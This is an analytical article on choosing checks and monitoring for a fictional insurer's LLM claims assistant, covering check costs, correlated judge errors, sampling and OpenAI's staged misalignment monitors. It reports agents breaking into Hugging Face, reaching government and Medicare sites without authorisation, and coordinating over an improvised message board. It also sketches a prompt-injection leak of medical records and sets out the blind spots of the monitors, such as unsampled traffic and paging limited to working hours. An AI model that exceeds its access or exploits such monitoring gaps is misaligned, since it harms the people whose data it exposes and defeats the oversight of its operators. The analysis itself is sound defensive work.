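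A check on a step's input can't prevent errors that the step makes itself. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) expresses this in a simple model:

error rate after the step = *g* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *d*) × *m*

Here *g* is the probability that the step itself fails, *m* is the probability that its input is already wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong inputs the check removes. Suppose the language model misjudges 5% of claims and receives the wrong policy text for 3%. Without a check, the error rate is 7.85%. A perfect check on the policy text would lower it only to 5%. If the model instead misjudged 1% of claims and received the wrong text for 7%, the same check would lower the error rate from 7.93% to 1%.

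The calculation changes if a step's output later becomes its own input, as it might if the assistant updated a customer's file after every claim and relied on that file for the next one. A better check then also reduces future wrong inputs. The error rate settles at *g* ÷ (*g* + *d* − *g* × *d*), where *g* is the probability that an update introduces an error and *d* is the share of wrong inputs the check removes. If *g* is 2%, a check that removes half of the wrong inputs leaves 3.9% of files wrong, and one that removes 90% leaves 2.2%. With no check, every file in this model eventually becomes wrong, because nothing repairs the errors.

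### Five possible checks for the claims assistant

The next table applies the procedure to the whole assistant. All the figures are invented. The percentages are detection rates, and the daily costs include handling flags.

| Failure | Daily loss | Output check | Intake validation | Retrieval check | Payment rules | Full-trace review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread documents | $400 | 12% | 90% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
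| Wrong policy text | $300 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Figures the model makes up | $500 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong payments | $600 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Serving bugs | $200 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Daily cost of the check | | $250 | $40 | $120 | $60 | $700 |
| Loss prevented if used alone | | $598 | $360 | $330 | $480 | $1,300 |

The retrieval check catches some misread documents because a wrong treatment code can make the search return clauses unrelated to the claim. In the full-trace review, a language model reads the complete record of every run. This review prevents the most loss of any single check, but it is the most expensive.

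To combine checks, the insurer needs to know how often they miss the same cases. The simplest assumption is that misses are independent, meaning a misread invoice that gets past intake validation is no harder for the output check to catch than any other. The share of failures that gets past every check is then the product of the individual miss rates. Intake validation, the output check and the retrieval check would together miss 0.10 × 0.88 × 0.70, or about 6%, of misread documents.

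The insurer starts with the check that prevents the most loss per dollar. It then recalculates that figure for the other checks, because the first one leaves less for them to catch.

| Check added | Further loss prevented | Daily cost | Loss prevented per dollar | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake validation | $360 | $40 | $9.00 | $1,640 |
| Payment rules | $480 | $60 | $8.00 | $1,160 |
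| Output check | $507 | $250 | $2.03 | $653 |
| Retrieval check | $158 | $120 | $1.31 | $496 |
| Full-trace review | $330 | $700 | $0.47 | $165 |

The recalculation changes how the checks rank. Used alone, the retrieval check prevents $2.75 in losses per dollar spent and the output check prevents $2.39. Once intake validation catches most of the misread documents, the retrieval check has fewer left to find and prevents less per dollar than the output check.

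The insurer should stop after the first four checks, which prevent about $1,504 of loss a day for $470. The full-trace review alone would prevent $1,300 a day for $700, but as a fifth check it would prevent only about $330 more, less than half its cost. Adding it would be worthwhile only if all the losses were about 2.1 times as large. Comparing all 32 combinations of the five possible checks confirms that these four are the best choice.

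### Diminishing returns

The full-trace review is worth $1,300 a day on its own, but its value falls to $772 once intake validation and payment rules are in place, then to $437 with the output check added and $330 with the retrieval check added. Adding a check to a small set of checks prevents at least as much additional loss as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one, a property mathematicians call submodularity.

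Submodularity holds whether or not the checks' misses are independent, as long as each check works by itself and the insurer counts each failure once. A new check then contributes only the failures that all the others missed, and adding checks to a set never increases the number of failures it misses. The exception is a pair of checks that work only together. For example, a list of payment instructions and a list of bank transfers may each look normal, but comparing them reveals a duplicate payment. The insurer should enter such a pair in the table as a single check, because the procedure may otherwise reject both halves.

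A greedy method adds whichever item currently looks best at each step. It can go wrong because an early choice may fit poorly with later ones. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if an operator may choose a fixed number of checks, and adding a check never reduces the loss prevented, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. Suppose the operator may choose *k* checks. Adding the best possible set of *k* would close the whole gap between the current result and the optimum, so at least one check in that set would close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself. Each round, the greedy method picks a check at least as good as that one. After *k* rounds, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

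This guarantee does not account for prices. If the insurer may choose any two checks and considers only loss prevented, the greedy method picks the full-trace review and intake validation. Together they prevent $1,516 a day for $740. The four cheaper checks prevent only $12 less for $470. Ranking by loss prevented per dollar is better here, but it can fail under a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is $100, one check costs $1 and prevents $2, and another costs $100 and prevents $100. The ranking selects the $1 check first, which leaves too little money for the other.

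In 2007, Leskovec and colleagues dealt with unequal costs when choosing where to place sensors that detect outbreaks, such as contamination spreading through a water network. Stanford SNAP's *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of course notes, describes their method, CELF. It runs the greedy method twice, once ignoring costs and once ranking by benefit per unit of cost, and keeps the better result. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best result possible within the budget, though the actual result is often much closer to the best. CELF also saves computing time. A sensor's added value can only fall as others join it, so the method can rule out any sensor whose old estimate is already too low without recalculating it.

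Neither guarantee covers the insurer's rule of adding checks until the next one costs more than the loss it prevents, because adding a check can reduce the loss prevented minus the cost. The insurer can try every combination of five checks, but with 20 there would be more than a million. It would then have to rely more on the greedy method, and should at least test whether swapping or removing a check improves the result.

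The work on sensors also accounts for time. It values a sensor by the harm its alarm prevents, so an early alarm is worth at least as much as a late one. Stanford SNAP uses this to show why returns diminish, by comparing a small set of sensors with a larger set that includes it. If a new sensor detects an outbreak later than the small set does, it helps neither set. If it detects the outbreak before the small set but after the larger one, it helps only the small set. If it is earlier than both, it helps both, but it helps the small set at least as much because that set would not have detected the outbreak any sooner than the larger one.

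For the claims assistant, a check's detection rate doesn't show whether it catches errors in time to prevent a loss. Payment rules can stop a transfer, but a check on the letter may find the error only after the money has been sent. If the insurer recovers half of such payments, it should credit this output check with preventing half of the loss on each one it catches.

### Checks that miss the same cases

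The assumption that misses are independent is probably wrong for several of these checks, especially if they use similar language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A model used as a judge tended to overrate weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

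Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in more recent models. They gave judges pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of about 0.21. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

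10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

This measures how much independent evidence the ten votes contain. It doesn't mean that three or four of the judges would do equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two checks each miss 8% of failures, 0.64% of failures get past both when the checks' errors are independent, and about 4.8% do when the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

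Using frontier judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent, as these were about as correlated across companies as among three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight judges, at 0.07. A mixed group of 11 judges provided more independent evidence than either kind alone, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding a weak judge can make the vote less accurate even if its errors differ from those of the other judges.

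A second judge may not help much, even if its design is very different from the first's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the agreement between judges may come from the human ratings used as the standard. If the raters followed unwritten conventions, the judges could all be marked wrong on the same cases.

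To test how much its plan depends on the checks being independent, the insurer can redo the calculation assuming they overlap completely. Together, they would then catch only as much of each failure as the best of them catches alone. The four chosen checks would prevent $1,450 of losses a day instead of $1,504, a small difference because they mostly catch different failures. The retrieval check would add exactly the $120 it costs. But the full-trace review, as a fifth check, would add only $50 instead of $330, and losses would have to be 14 times as large for it to cover its cost.

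According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), stages of validation can share a blind spot if their models learned from the same data. Checks that use the same evidence have this problem too, whatever models they run on. Before paying for another model, the insurer should therefore look for a check that uses different evidence, such as the scanned invoice or the bank's own record of the payment.

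### Which estimates matter

The detection rates in the table are guesses, and a single percentage leaves out a lot of variation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that the performance of language-model monitors varied substantially with the task type and prompt wording. Monitors that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. Monitors often failed to notice sycophancy and bias, whichever prompt they received.

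The insurer doesn't need precise values for everything. For each of the four checks, it can keep the other three in place and calculate how low the most important detection rate could fall before that check was no longer worth its cost.

| Check | Loss it prevents on top of the other three | Daily cost | Lowest detection rate at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake validation | $222 | $40 | 16% of misread documents (estimate: 90%) |
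| Payment rules | $432 | $60 | 11% of wrong payments (estimate: 80%) |
| Output check | $442 | $250 | 22% of made-up figures (estimate: 60%) |
| Retrieval check | $158 | $120 | 52% of wrong policy texts (estimate: 70%) |

Intake validation and payment rules would be worth their cost even if the estimates were badly wrong. The retrieval check is worth its cost only if its estimated rate is fairly accurate, so the insurer should measure that rate first, for instance by planting outdated clauses. If all the losses are half what the insurer estimated, the retrieval check costs more than it saves, and the output check prevents only about $253 in losses for its $250 cost.

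### Failures missing from the list

A more serious weakness is that the table contains only failures somebody has thought of. If OpenAI had drawn up such a table before its 2025 update to GPT-4o, it would probably have left out sycophancy. Checks get credit only for catching the listed failures, so the procedure favours narrow checks over broad ones that might catch something new. This is the best argument for watching the whole pipeline.

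The insurer can estimate how large the unlisted losses would have to be to justify the full-trace review. Suppose the review catches half of the unlisted failures, the output check catches 10%, and the other three checks catch none. If the review and the output check miss failures independently, the review would prevent 45% of the unlisted losses beyond what the output check already prevents. The review is $370 a day short of paying for itself, so unlisted losses would have to be about $820 a day, or 29% of all losses, listed and unlisted.

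The insurer can roughly judge whether 29% is plausible by going through the last few years of losses and marking those of a type that wasn't on any list when they happened. A new system has no such history and changes quickly, which strengthens the case for broad monitoring in its first months. As the insurer discovers failures and builds cheap checks for them, there is less left for the full-trace review to find.

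The 50% is the least reliable number in this calculation, because a reviewer with access to everything may still not recognise an unfamiliar failure. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-4o excused an agent's download of a hacking tool. A full trace may also lack the relevant evidence, for instance if the fault is in the training data. If the insurer mainly wants to discover new types of failure that recur, reviewing a sample of runs may be enough and would cost less.

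### Adding one severe failure

The failures so far have been frequent and fairly cheap. Now suppose the insurer considers a rare, expensive one, in which a claim form contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, sending thousands of customers' medical records to an outside address. The insurer estimates the damage at $5 million and the probability at one in 10,000 on any given day, or about once in 27 years. The expected loss is $500 a day, less than the loss from wrong payments.

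None of the four chosen checks would catch this transfer of records, because the invoice, the clauses, the payment and the letter could all be correct. Suppose the full-trace review covers every step before the assistant carries it out and would stop 80% of such transfers. It would then prevent another $400 in losses a day. That brings its total as a fifth check to $730 a day, which is now $30 more than it costs. If the review took place the next morning, it would prevent almost none of the loss from these transfers, because the insurer can't recall the records.

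If the attack succeeds once in 30 years instead of once in 27, the review again costs more than the losses it prevents, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely.

Now that the failure is on the list, though, the insurer can design a narrower check for it. A rule that blocks any transfer of customer records to an unapproved address might cost $30 a day and stop 95% of such leaks. It would prevent $475 in losses a day, almost $16 per dollar spent, and rank first, ahead of intake validation. The full-trace review would then prevent only another $350 in losses a day, half its cost.

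Expected loss may also be the wrong standard for a failure that could ruin the insurer or permanently harm its customers. The insurer could instead set a limit on the probability that such a failure ever happens. Without a check, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 31%. The rule lowers it to 1.8%, and the rule combined with the full-trace review lowers it to 0.4%. If the insurer's directors accept no more than 1%, they need both, regardless of how the checks rank by dollars. The 0.4% assumes that the two checks miss leaks independently. If the review misses every transfer that the rule misses, the risk stays at 1.8%.

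## Choosing how much traffic to check, and at what cost

Checking a sample of cases can be worth paying for even where checking every case isn't, because repairing a recurring fault found in the sample also protects the cases nobody examined. The all-or-none rule, by which the insurer should run a check on every case or on none, leaves out this benefit and counts only the losses prevented in the cases examined. The size of the sample depends on what each check costs and how long the insurer can wait for evidence.

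### What wide coverage costs

Monitoring most obviously requires computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the figure doesn't show what share of all its computing power goes to monitoring. The overhead varies a great deal with the workload, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*.

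Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check conversations for content that violates a written set of rules. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% in the original version to about 1% in the 2026 successor. The newer version runs a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

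The saving comes mostly from how little traffic reaches the expensive stage:

total overhead = overhead of the light check + share passed on × overhead of the expensive check

If the heavy check still added 23% overhead when run on all traffic, and the light one added almost none, Anthropic could send about 4% of its traffic to the heavy check and keep total overhead near 1%. The real share may be different, since the heavy check may have changed too.

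The light check can be an activation probe. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's probes with Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's probes read all the model's layers and judge the request and answer together, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and judge only the request. Anthropic's probes did well when testers attacked them with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind worked on detecting cyberattacks, which are harder to classify, and known tricks for getting past safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Both companies were looking for misuse by people, so the 1% overhead may not carry over to monitoring an agent that misbehaves by itself.

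Reviewing actions before they run also causes delay. The Indian Express describes a monitor from METR that reviews each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If an action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a person. If the claims assistant takes 30 steps per claim and each review takes four seconds, every claim takes two minutes longer. Reviewing only the payment step would add four seconds per claim. False alarms add further delay. The assistant takes 300,000 steps a day, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would stop it 300 times a day, each time until a clerk cleared the step. The monitor can instead run alongside the agent without delaying it, as OpenAI's does during training, but then a harmful action may be over before the alert arrives.

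Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find the records impractically expensive to store and process. For a business the size of the invented insurer, storage alone looks manageable, but having a model read all the records would cost far more. If one claim's trace takes up two megabytes, a year of traces takes up 7.3 terabytes, which would cost about $146 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte.

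In autumn 2026, OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records in this way for unauthorised activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Indian Express attributes the cost figure to the company but gives no breakdown. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) traces the cost figure to a Guardian article of October 3 and the 50 petabytes to an OpenAI blog post.

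This is the price of searching old records, so it is a poor guide to the cost of live monitoring. The search is also slow. On September 29, OpenAI discovered that in June its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on bushfires.

Staff are the other large expense. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who sort through thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. Suppose the insurer's output check correctly flags 24 wrong letters a day and wrongly flags 1% of letters, or about 100. If a clerk needs six minutes to compare each flagged letter with the invoice, the 124 flags take more than 12 hours a day.

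### How long a sample takes to reveal a fault

Suppose the insurer only counts the flags and nobody reads them. From past months, the insurer knows that the output check raises about 100 false alarms a day. Then the intake software starts to misread long invoices, and the count rises by 24.

The count also varies by chance. If false alarms occur independently, the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is about the square root of the average, so 10 for a daily average of 100. An excess of 24 on one day is 2.4 standard deviations, which is suspicious but could still be chance. Over several days, the excess grows in proportion to the time, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. The average excess reaches three standard deviations after:

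days = 9 × false alarms per day ÷ (share checked × recognised errors per day²)

Both daily figures are for full coverage. If every case is checked, the answer is 9 × 100 ÷ 24², or about 1.6 days.

| Share of cases checked | Recognised errors a day | False alarms a day | Days until the excess stands out | Wrong letters sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 100 | 1.6 | 94 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 20 | 7.8 | 469 |
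| 5% | 1.2 | 5 | 31 | 1,875 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 1 | 156 | 9,375 |

In every row, the insurer has to check about 15,600 cases before it can detect the fault. A smaller sample takes longer to reach that number, and 60 wrong letters go out each day in the meantime. Sampling saves money on days when nothing is wrong, and most systems have no fault on most days.

A better check shortens the wait more than a larger sample does. If the insurer cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.25%, a 5% sample needs about eight days instead of 31, the same improvement as checking four times as many cases. Doubling the number of errors the check recognises has the same effect, because the formula squares that number.

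These times are averages and assume a constant false alarm rate. A new letter template that raises false alarms from 1% to 1.24% would look exactly like the fault at intake.

Reading the flags reveals a problem much faster than counting them. A 5% sample produces about six flags a day, which a clerk can compare with the invoices in 37 minutes. The chance that at least one flag is a real error is 70% on the first day and 97% within three days. The clerk may take the first misread invoice for a one-off, but two or three misread long invoices should be enough to prompt a check of the intake software.

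Examining fewer cases more thoroughly can be better still. Experts who follow 100 random claims a day from invoice to letter would see an average of two of the 200 misread invoices, and none on about 13% of days.

### When a sample finds nothing

A sample with no failures doesn't prove that there are none in the rest of the traffic, but it does limit how common they are likely to be. By the rule of three, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule works because the chance of drawing *n* good cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ when a share *p* of all cases are bad, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

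An insurer that checks 500 claims and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.6%. With 10,000 claims a day, that could still mean up to 60 failures a day. After 30 days with no failures found, the sample contains 15,000 claims and the limit falls to 0.02%, or two failures a day, provided the rate was the same throughout the month.

The rule also assumes that the check detects every failure in the sample. If it detects only 40%, as the output check does with wrong letters, the limit becomes 7.5 ÷ *n*, and 500 clean results give a limit of 150 wrong letters a day. A check that can't detect a type of failure provides no limit for it, however large the sample.

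### Why random samples fail on rare, severe failures

Random sampling works well for the misread invoices because the insurer has many chances to find the fault. But if the assistant sends thousands of medical records to an outsider in a single run, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing that run, and finding it later doesn't bring the records back.

Anthropic reviewed some of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That traffic included cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation. At 0.2%, each run has a one in 500 chance of review, and it would take about 1,500 bad runs for a 95% chance that the sample included at least one.

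The all-or-none rule applies again to failures like these, because after the first one there may be no later cases to protect. The insurer should check every action that could cause such damage, even if the check is only a simple rule that blocks transfers to unapproved addresses, and sample everything else. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise advise companies to monitor high-stakes deployments heavily and others lightly. They argue that companies now decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets and should decide based on the level of risk.

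When the insurer checks some claims at a higher rate than others, it has to weight the errors it finds to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose it checks all 200 claims above €10,000 and a random 5% of the other 9,800, and finds four errors among the large claims and three among the rest. Each of the three represents about 20 errors, since the insurer checked one in 20 of those claims. The estimate is 4 + 3 × 20 = 64 errors in 10,000 claims, or 0.64%. Dividing the seven errors by the 690 claims checked would give 1%, which is too high because large claims are overrepresented in the sample.

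An operator can also use a model to select what to examine. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most valuable for safety evaluation. This should find more failures per check than random sampling if the classifiers can roughly recognize failures. But they may miss unfamiliar ones, so the operator still needs a random sample.

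### Deciding at the start or the end of a run

An operator that can't keep every trace must choose which to record. Google's tracing system Dapper, which the company described in 2010, made this choice at the start of each request. Its first production version recorded about one request in 1,024. That was enough for Google's busiest services, where any notable pattern would recur thousands of times. Services with little traffic needed a higher rate.

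Websites still use the same approach. The software behind The Next Web's site draws a random number between 0 and 1 for a visit and records a trace if the number is below 0.05. For one visit to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it drew 0.669, so it recorded no trace.

Deciding at the start of a run whether to record it keeps overhead low because the system collects nothing for the other 95% of runs. If every component follows the same decision, the recorded traces are also complete. But nobody knows at the start whether a run will fail.

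An operator that waits until a run has ended can keep every trace with an error, an unusually large payment or a flag from a monitor, plus a random share of the rest. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for collecting traces, supports choosing traces either at the start of a run or after it ends.

If the insurer chooses 5% of claims at the start, it gets 500 traces, which contain on average 1.2 of the 24 errors that the output check flags. If it decides at the end instead, it can keep the traces of all 124 flagged claims and 5% of the remaining 9,876. That makes about 618 traces, 24% more, and they include all 24 errors.

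In exchange, the insurer has to run the output check on every letter and hold every trace until the run ends. If an agent waits three days for a missing document, its trace may stay open that long. The choice of which traces to keep also depends on how well the signals catch errors. Of the 200 misread invoices, 176 never lead to a flag, so their claims look normal at the end of the run, and the insurer keeps only about nine of those traces.

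### OpenAI's four layers

Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and described the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on October 29, 2026. The system reviews traffic in stages, running a cheap check on a lot of it and passing suspicious cases to increasingly expensive checks.

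Layer 0 consists of activation probes. In an earlier description of the system, OpenAI wrote that they run "at every sampled token", meaning every token the model generates, not a random selection. OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that caused false alarms. It is still testing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish).

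OpenAI sends two kinds of traffic straight to the next layer without checking them with probes, according to NDTV Profit. One comes from reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) on its most advanced models. The other comes from its employees' use of the coding agent Codex. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason. Skipping the probes means they can't wrongly clear this traffic, but OpenAI has to pay for the more expensive review of all of it.

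Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. When traffic skips the probes, Layer 1 reviews it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can work for hours without ending a turn, and OpenAI is moving towards a review at least every 30 minutes.

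If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the agent's entire history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need immediate action, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

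Layer 3 applies only to sensitive workloads, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with network logs, other technical records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. For other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

Where paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts can also pause the affected work automatically. Because of false alarms, OpenAI can't page people around the clock for everything. Diario TI reports that only alerts from training OpenAI's most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical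 alert within 30 minutes.

Even if a company can afford to have models read an enormous amount of traffic at the early layers, the capacity of its staff still limits how it can respond.

The choice of reviewing model also affects how many cases a monitor catches. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised a prompt for Sol. The company didn't publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many more cases Sol catches for its extra cost.

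### What the random 5% can reveal

The insurer could build a smaller version of this system. It rents its model and can't use activation probes, so its first stage might be a set of rules and a small text classifier. Chetan Arora of Monash University described one useful rule to The Indian Express after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare website. When the agent couldn't get access one way, it tried another, and Arora thinks a monitor should treat that sequence as a warning sign.

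Suppose the assistant seriously misbehaves in 50 of its 10,000 daily runs. The first stage costs $10 a day and flags 400 runs, including 30 of the 50. The insurer sends these 400, plus a random 5% of the other 9,600, to a language model that reviews each full trace for seven cents. The reviewer recognises 70% of the bad runs it reads.

| | Full-trace review of every run | Staged review |
|---|---|---|
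| Runs the language model reads | 10,000 | 880 |
| Daily cost | $700 | $72 |
| Bad runs it reads | 50 | 31 |
| Bad runs it recognises | 35 | about 22 |

The staged review finds about 62% as many bad runs for roughly a tenth of the cost. The shortfall comes mainly from the 20 bad runs that the first stage doesn't flag, because the reviewer reads only one of them on an average day.

The random 5% therefore contributes little to detection. It costs nearly $34 a day, almost half the total, and finds fewer than one bad run a day on average. Its purpose is to show how much the first stage misses, which takes more than one day of sampling. The chance that a day's sample contains none of the 20 unflagged bad runs is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The reviewer also misses some of the bad runs it reads, so the insurer will find none in the sample on 49% of days, but it will almost certainly find some within a week.

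Each bad run in the sample represents about 20 that the first stage didn't flag. If the reviewer finds three in a week, the best estimate is that the first stage missed 60, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. That range may be too wide to compare two versions of the first stage, but even its low end means the first stage misses more than the occasional case. The estimate includes only misconduct the reviewer can recognise, so for any kind the reviewer can't detect, it will be zero however many cases the first stage misses.

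The same limit applies to OpenAI's 5% sample. It can reveal a common form of misbehaviour that the probes miss, provided the reviewing model can detect it. But it offers almost no protection against a single catastrophic run that the probes don't flag, because that run has a 95% chance of not reaching the next layer.

### The Hugging Face replay

In the replay of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff enough time to interrupt the agents.

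Diario TI points out that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the reconstruction is a weak test of how the monitors would do on a new one. An early alert means little without the number of false alarms, since a monitor that constantly raised alerts would have passed the same test.

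An alert also has to lead to action, and a real alert in the weeks before the attack did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the people on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission.

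The new system would have given staff more context, and they might have decided differently. But the 30-hour lead also depends on when the alert arrives. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the attack began on a Saturday. Under the October rules, alerts from evaluations page people only during working hours. If an alert came at eight on a Friday evening and didn't trigger an automatic pause, it could wait until nine on Monday morning. That is 61 hours, about twice the lead in the replay.

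The September incident happened during a training run, and a person began reviewing the alert within minutes. OpenAI pages people at any hour only for frontier training, so that response time doesn't show how quickly staff would respond to an alert from an evaluation.

### Privacy and outside customers

OpenAI can read its own agents' transcripts, but it has made promises about who may see its customers' data and how long it keeps them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models across most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Its monitoring outside the company is of a narrower kind, though.

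For customers of OpenAI's most capable models, the system doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. According to Diario TI, the system covers requests that use tools through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through its older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context. A monitor that can't look back at earlier requests will have difficulty noticing an attack spread over several of them.

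Anthropic has tried to solve this problem by having the customer store the data. On November 23, 2026, it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Prompts and answers go into storage that the customer owns and encrypts. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and when it finds something suspicious, it creates a report with the type of harm and the relevant transcript IDs. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic deletes its temporary copies promptly and receives only metadata, such as the status of a case.

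This allows monitoring across sessions without giving Anthropic's staff access to confidential text. It also moves the cost of storage and human review to the customer, and relies on the customer to investigate honestly. That is reasonable if an outsider has hijacked the customer's agents, but much less so if the customer is misusing the model.

The insurer would be such a customer. Its traces contain diagnoses, bank details and scanned invoices, so it has good reason to limit who can read them and to delete them early. But if it deletes every trace after 30 days, it won't have the record of a claim when the policyholder complains on day 40.

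## Recording the whole pipeline to find the cause of a failure

If a complaint arrives on day 40 about one of the 400,000 claims the assistant has processed, the insurer can reconstruct how that claim was handled only if it kept a trace. The insurer doesn't have to review everything it records, so it chooses between a few checkpoints and the whole pipeline twice, once for recording and once for review.

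Reading traces costs far more than storing them. In the invented figures used so far, storing every trace costs about $146 a month, while having a model read them all costs $700 a day. The insurer can therefore record all 10,000 runs and read only the few dozen that are flagged or draw a complaint. Recording has to cover every step because nobody can later review a step that the system didn't record.

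Recording alone detects nothing, though, so a masked error stays in the trace until someone has a reason to look for it.

### What a usable trace holds

Every component has to copy the same run identifier into its records. Otherwise an engineer must guess which of several searches at 14:01 led to the payment at 14:02. The trace needs to contain each step's output and its full input, including standing instructions, earlier messages and retrieved text. For each tool call, it should contain the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

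Version numbers for the model, the prompts, the code and the data let an engineer compare runs before and after a change. If a run used a document labelled "current policy", the trace should record exactly which document and version that was, because the label will refer to a different document next year.

Suppose a customer submits a €1,200 invoice for physiotherapy on March 14, 2026. Her policy has covered up to €1,500 a year since January, but last year's limit was €800. The assistant pays €800, and she complains.

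| Step | Output | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Document intake | €1,200, treated March 14, 2026 | The scanned invoice |
| Retrieval | A clause with a limit of €800 | A query for the policy in force on May 1, 2025 |
| Model call | Pay €800, the policy limit | The claim and the €800 clause |
| Payment | €800 transferred | An instruction to pay €800 |
| Letter | "We have paid €800" | The decision and the clause |

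An engineer who has only the outputs can see that intake read the invoice correctly and that the search returned last year's clause, but not whether the search component is at fault. At least three explanations fit, and each needs a different repair: the document store may lack the new policy, the search may rank old policies above new ones, or the query may have asked for the wrong year.

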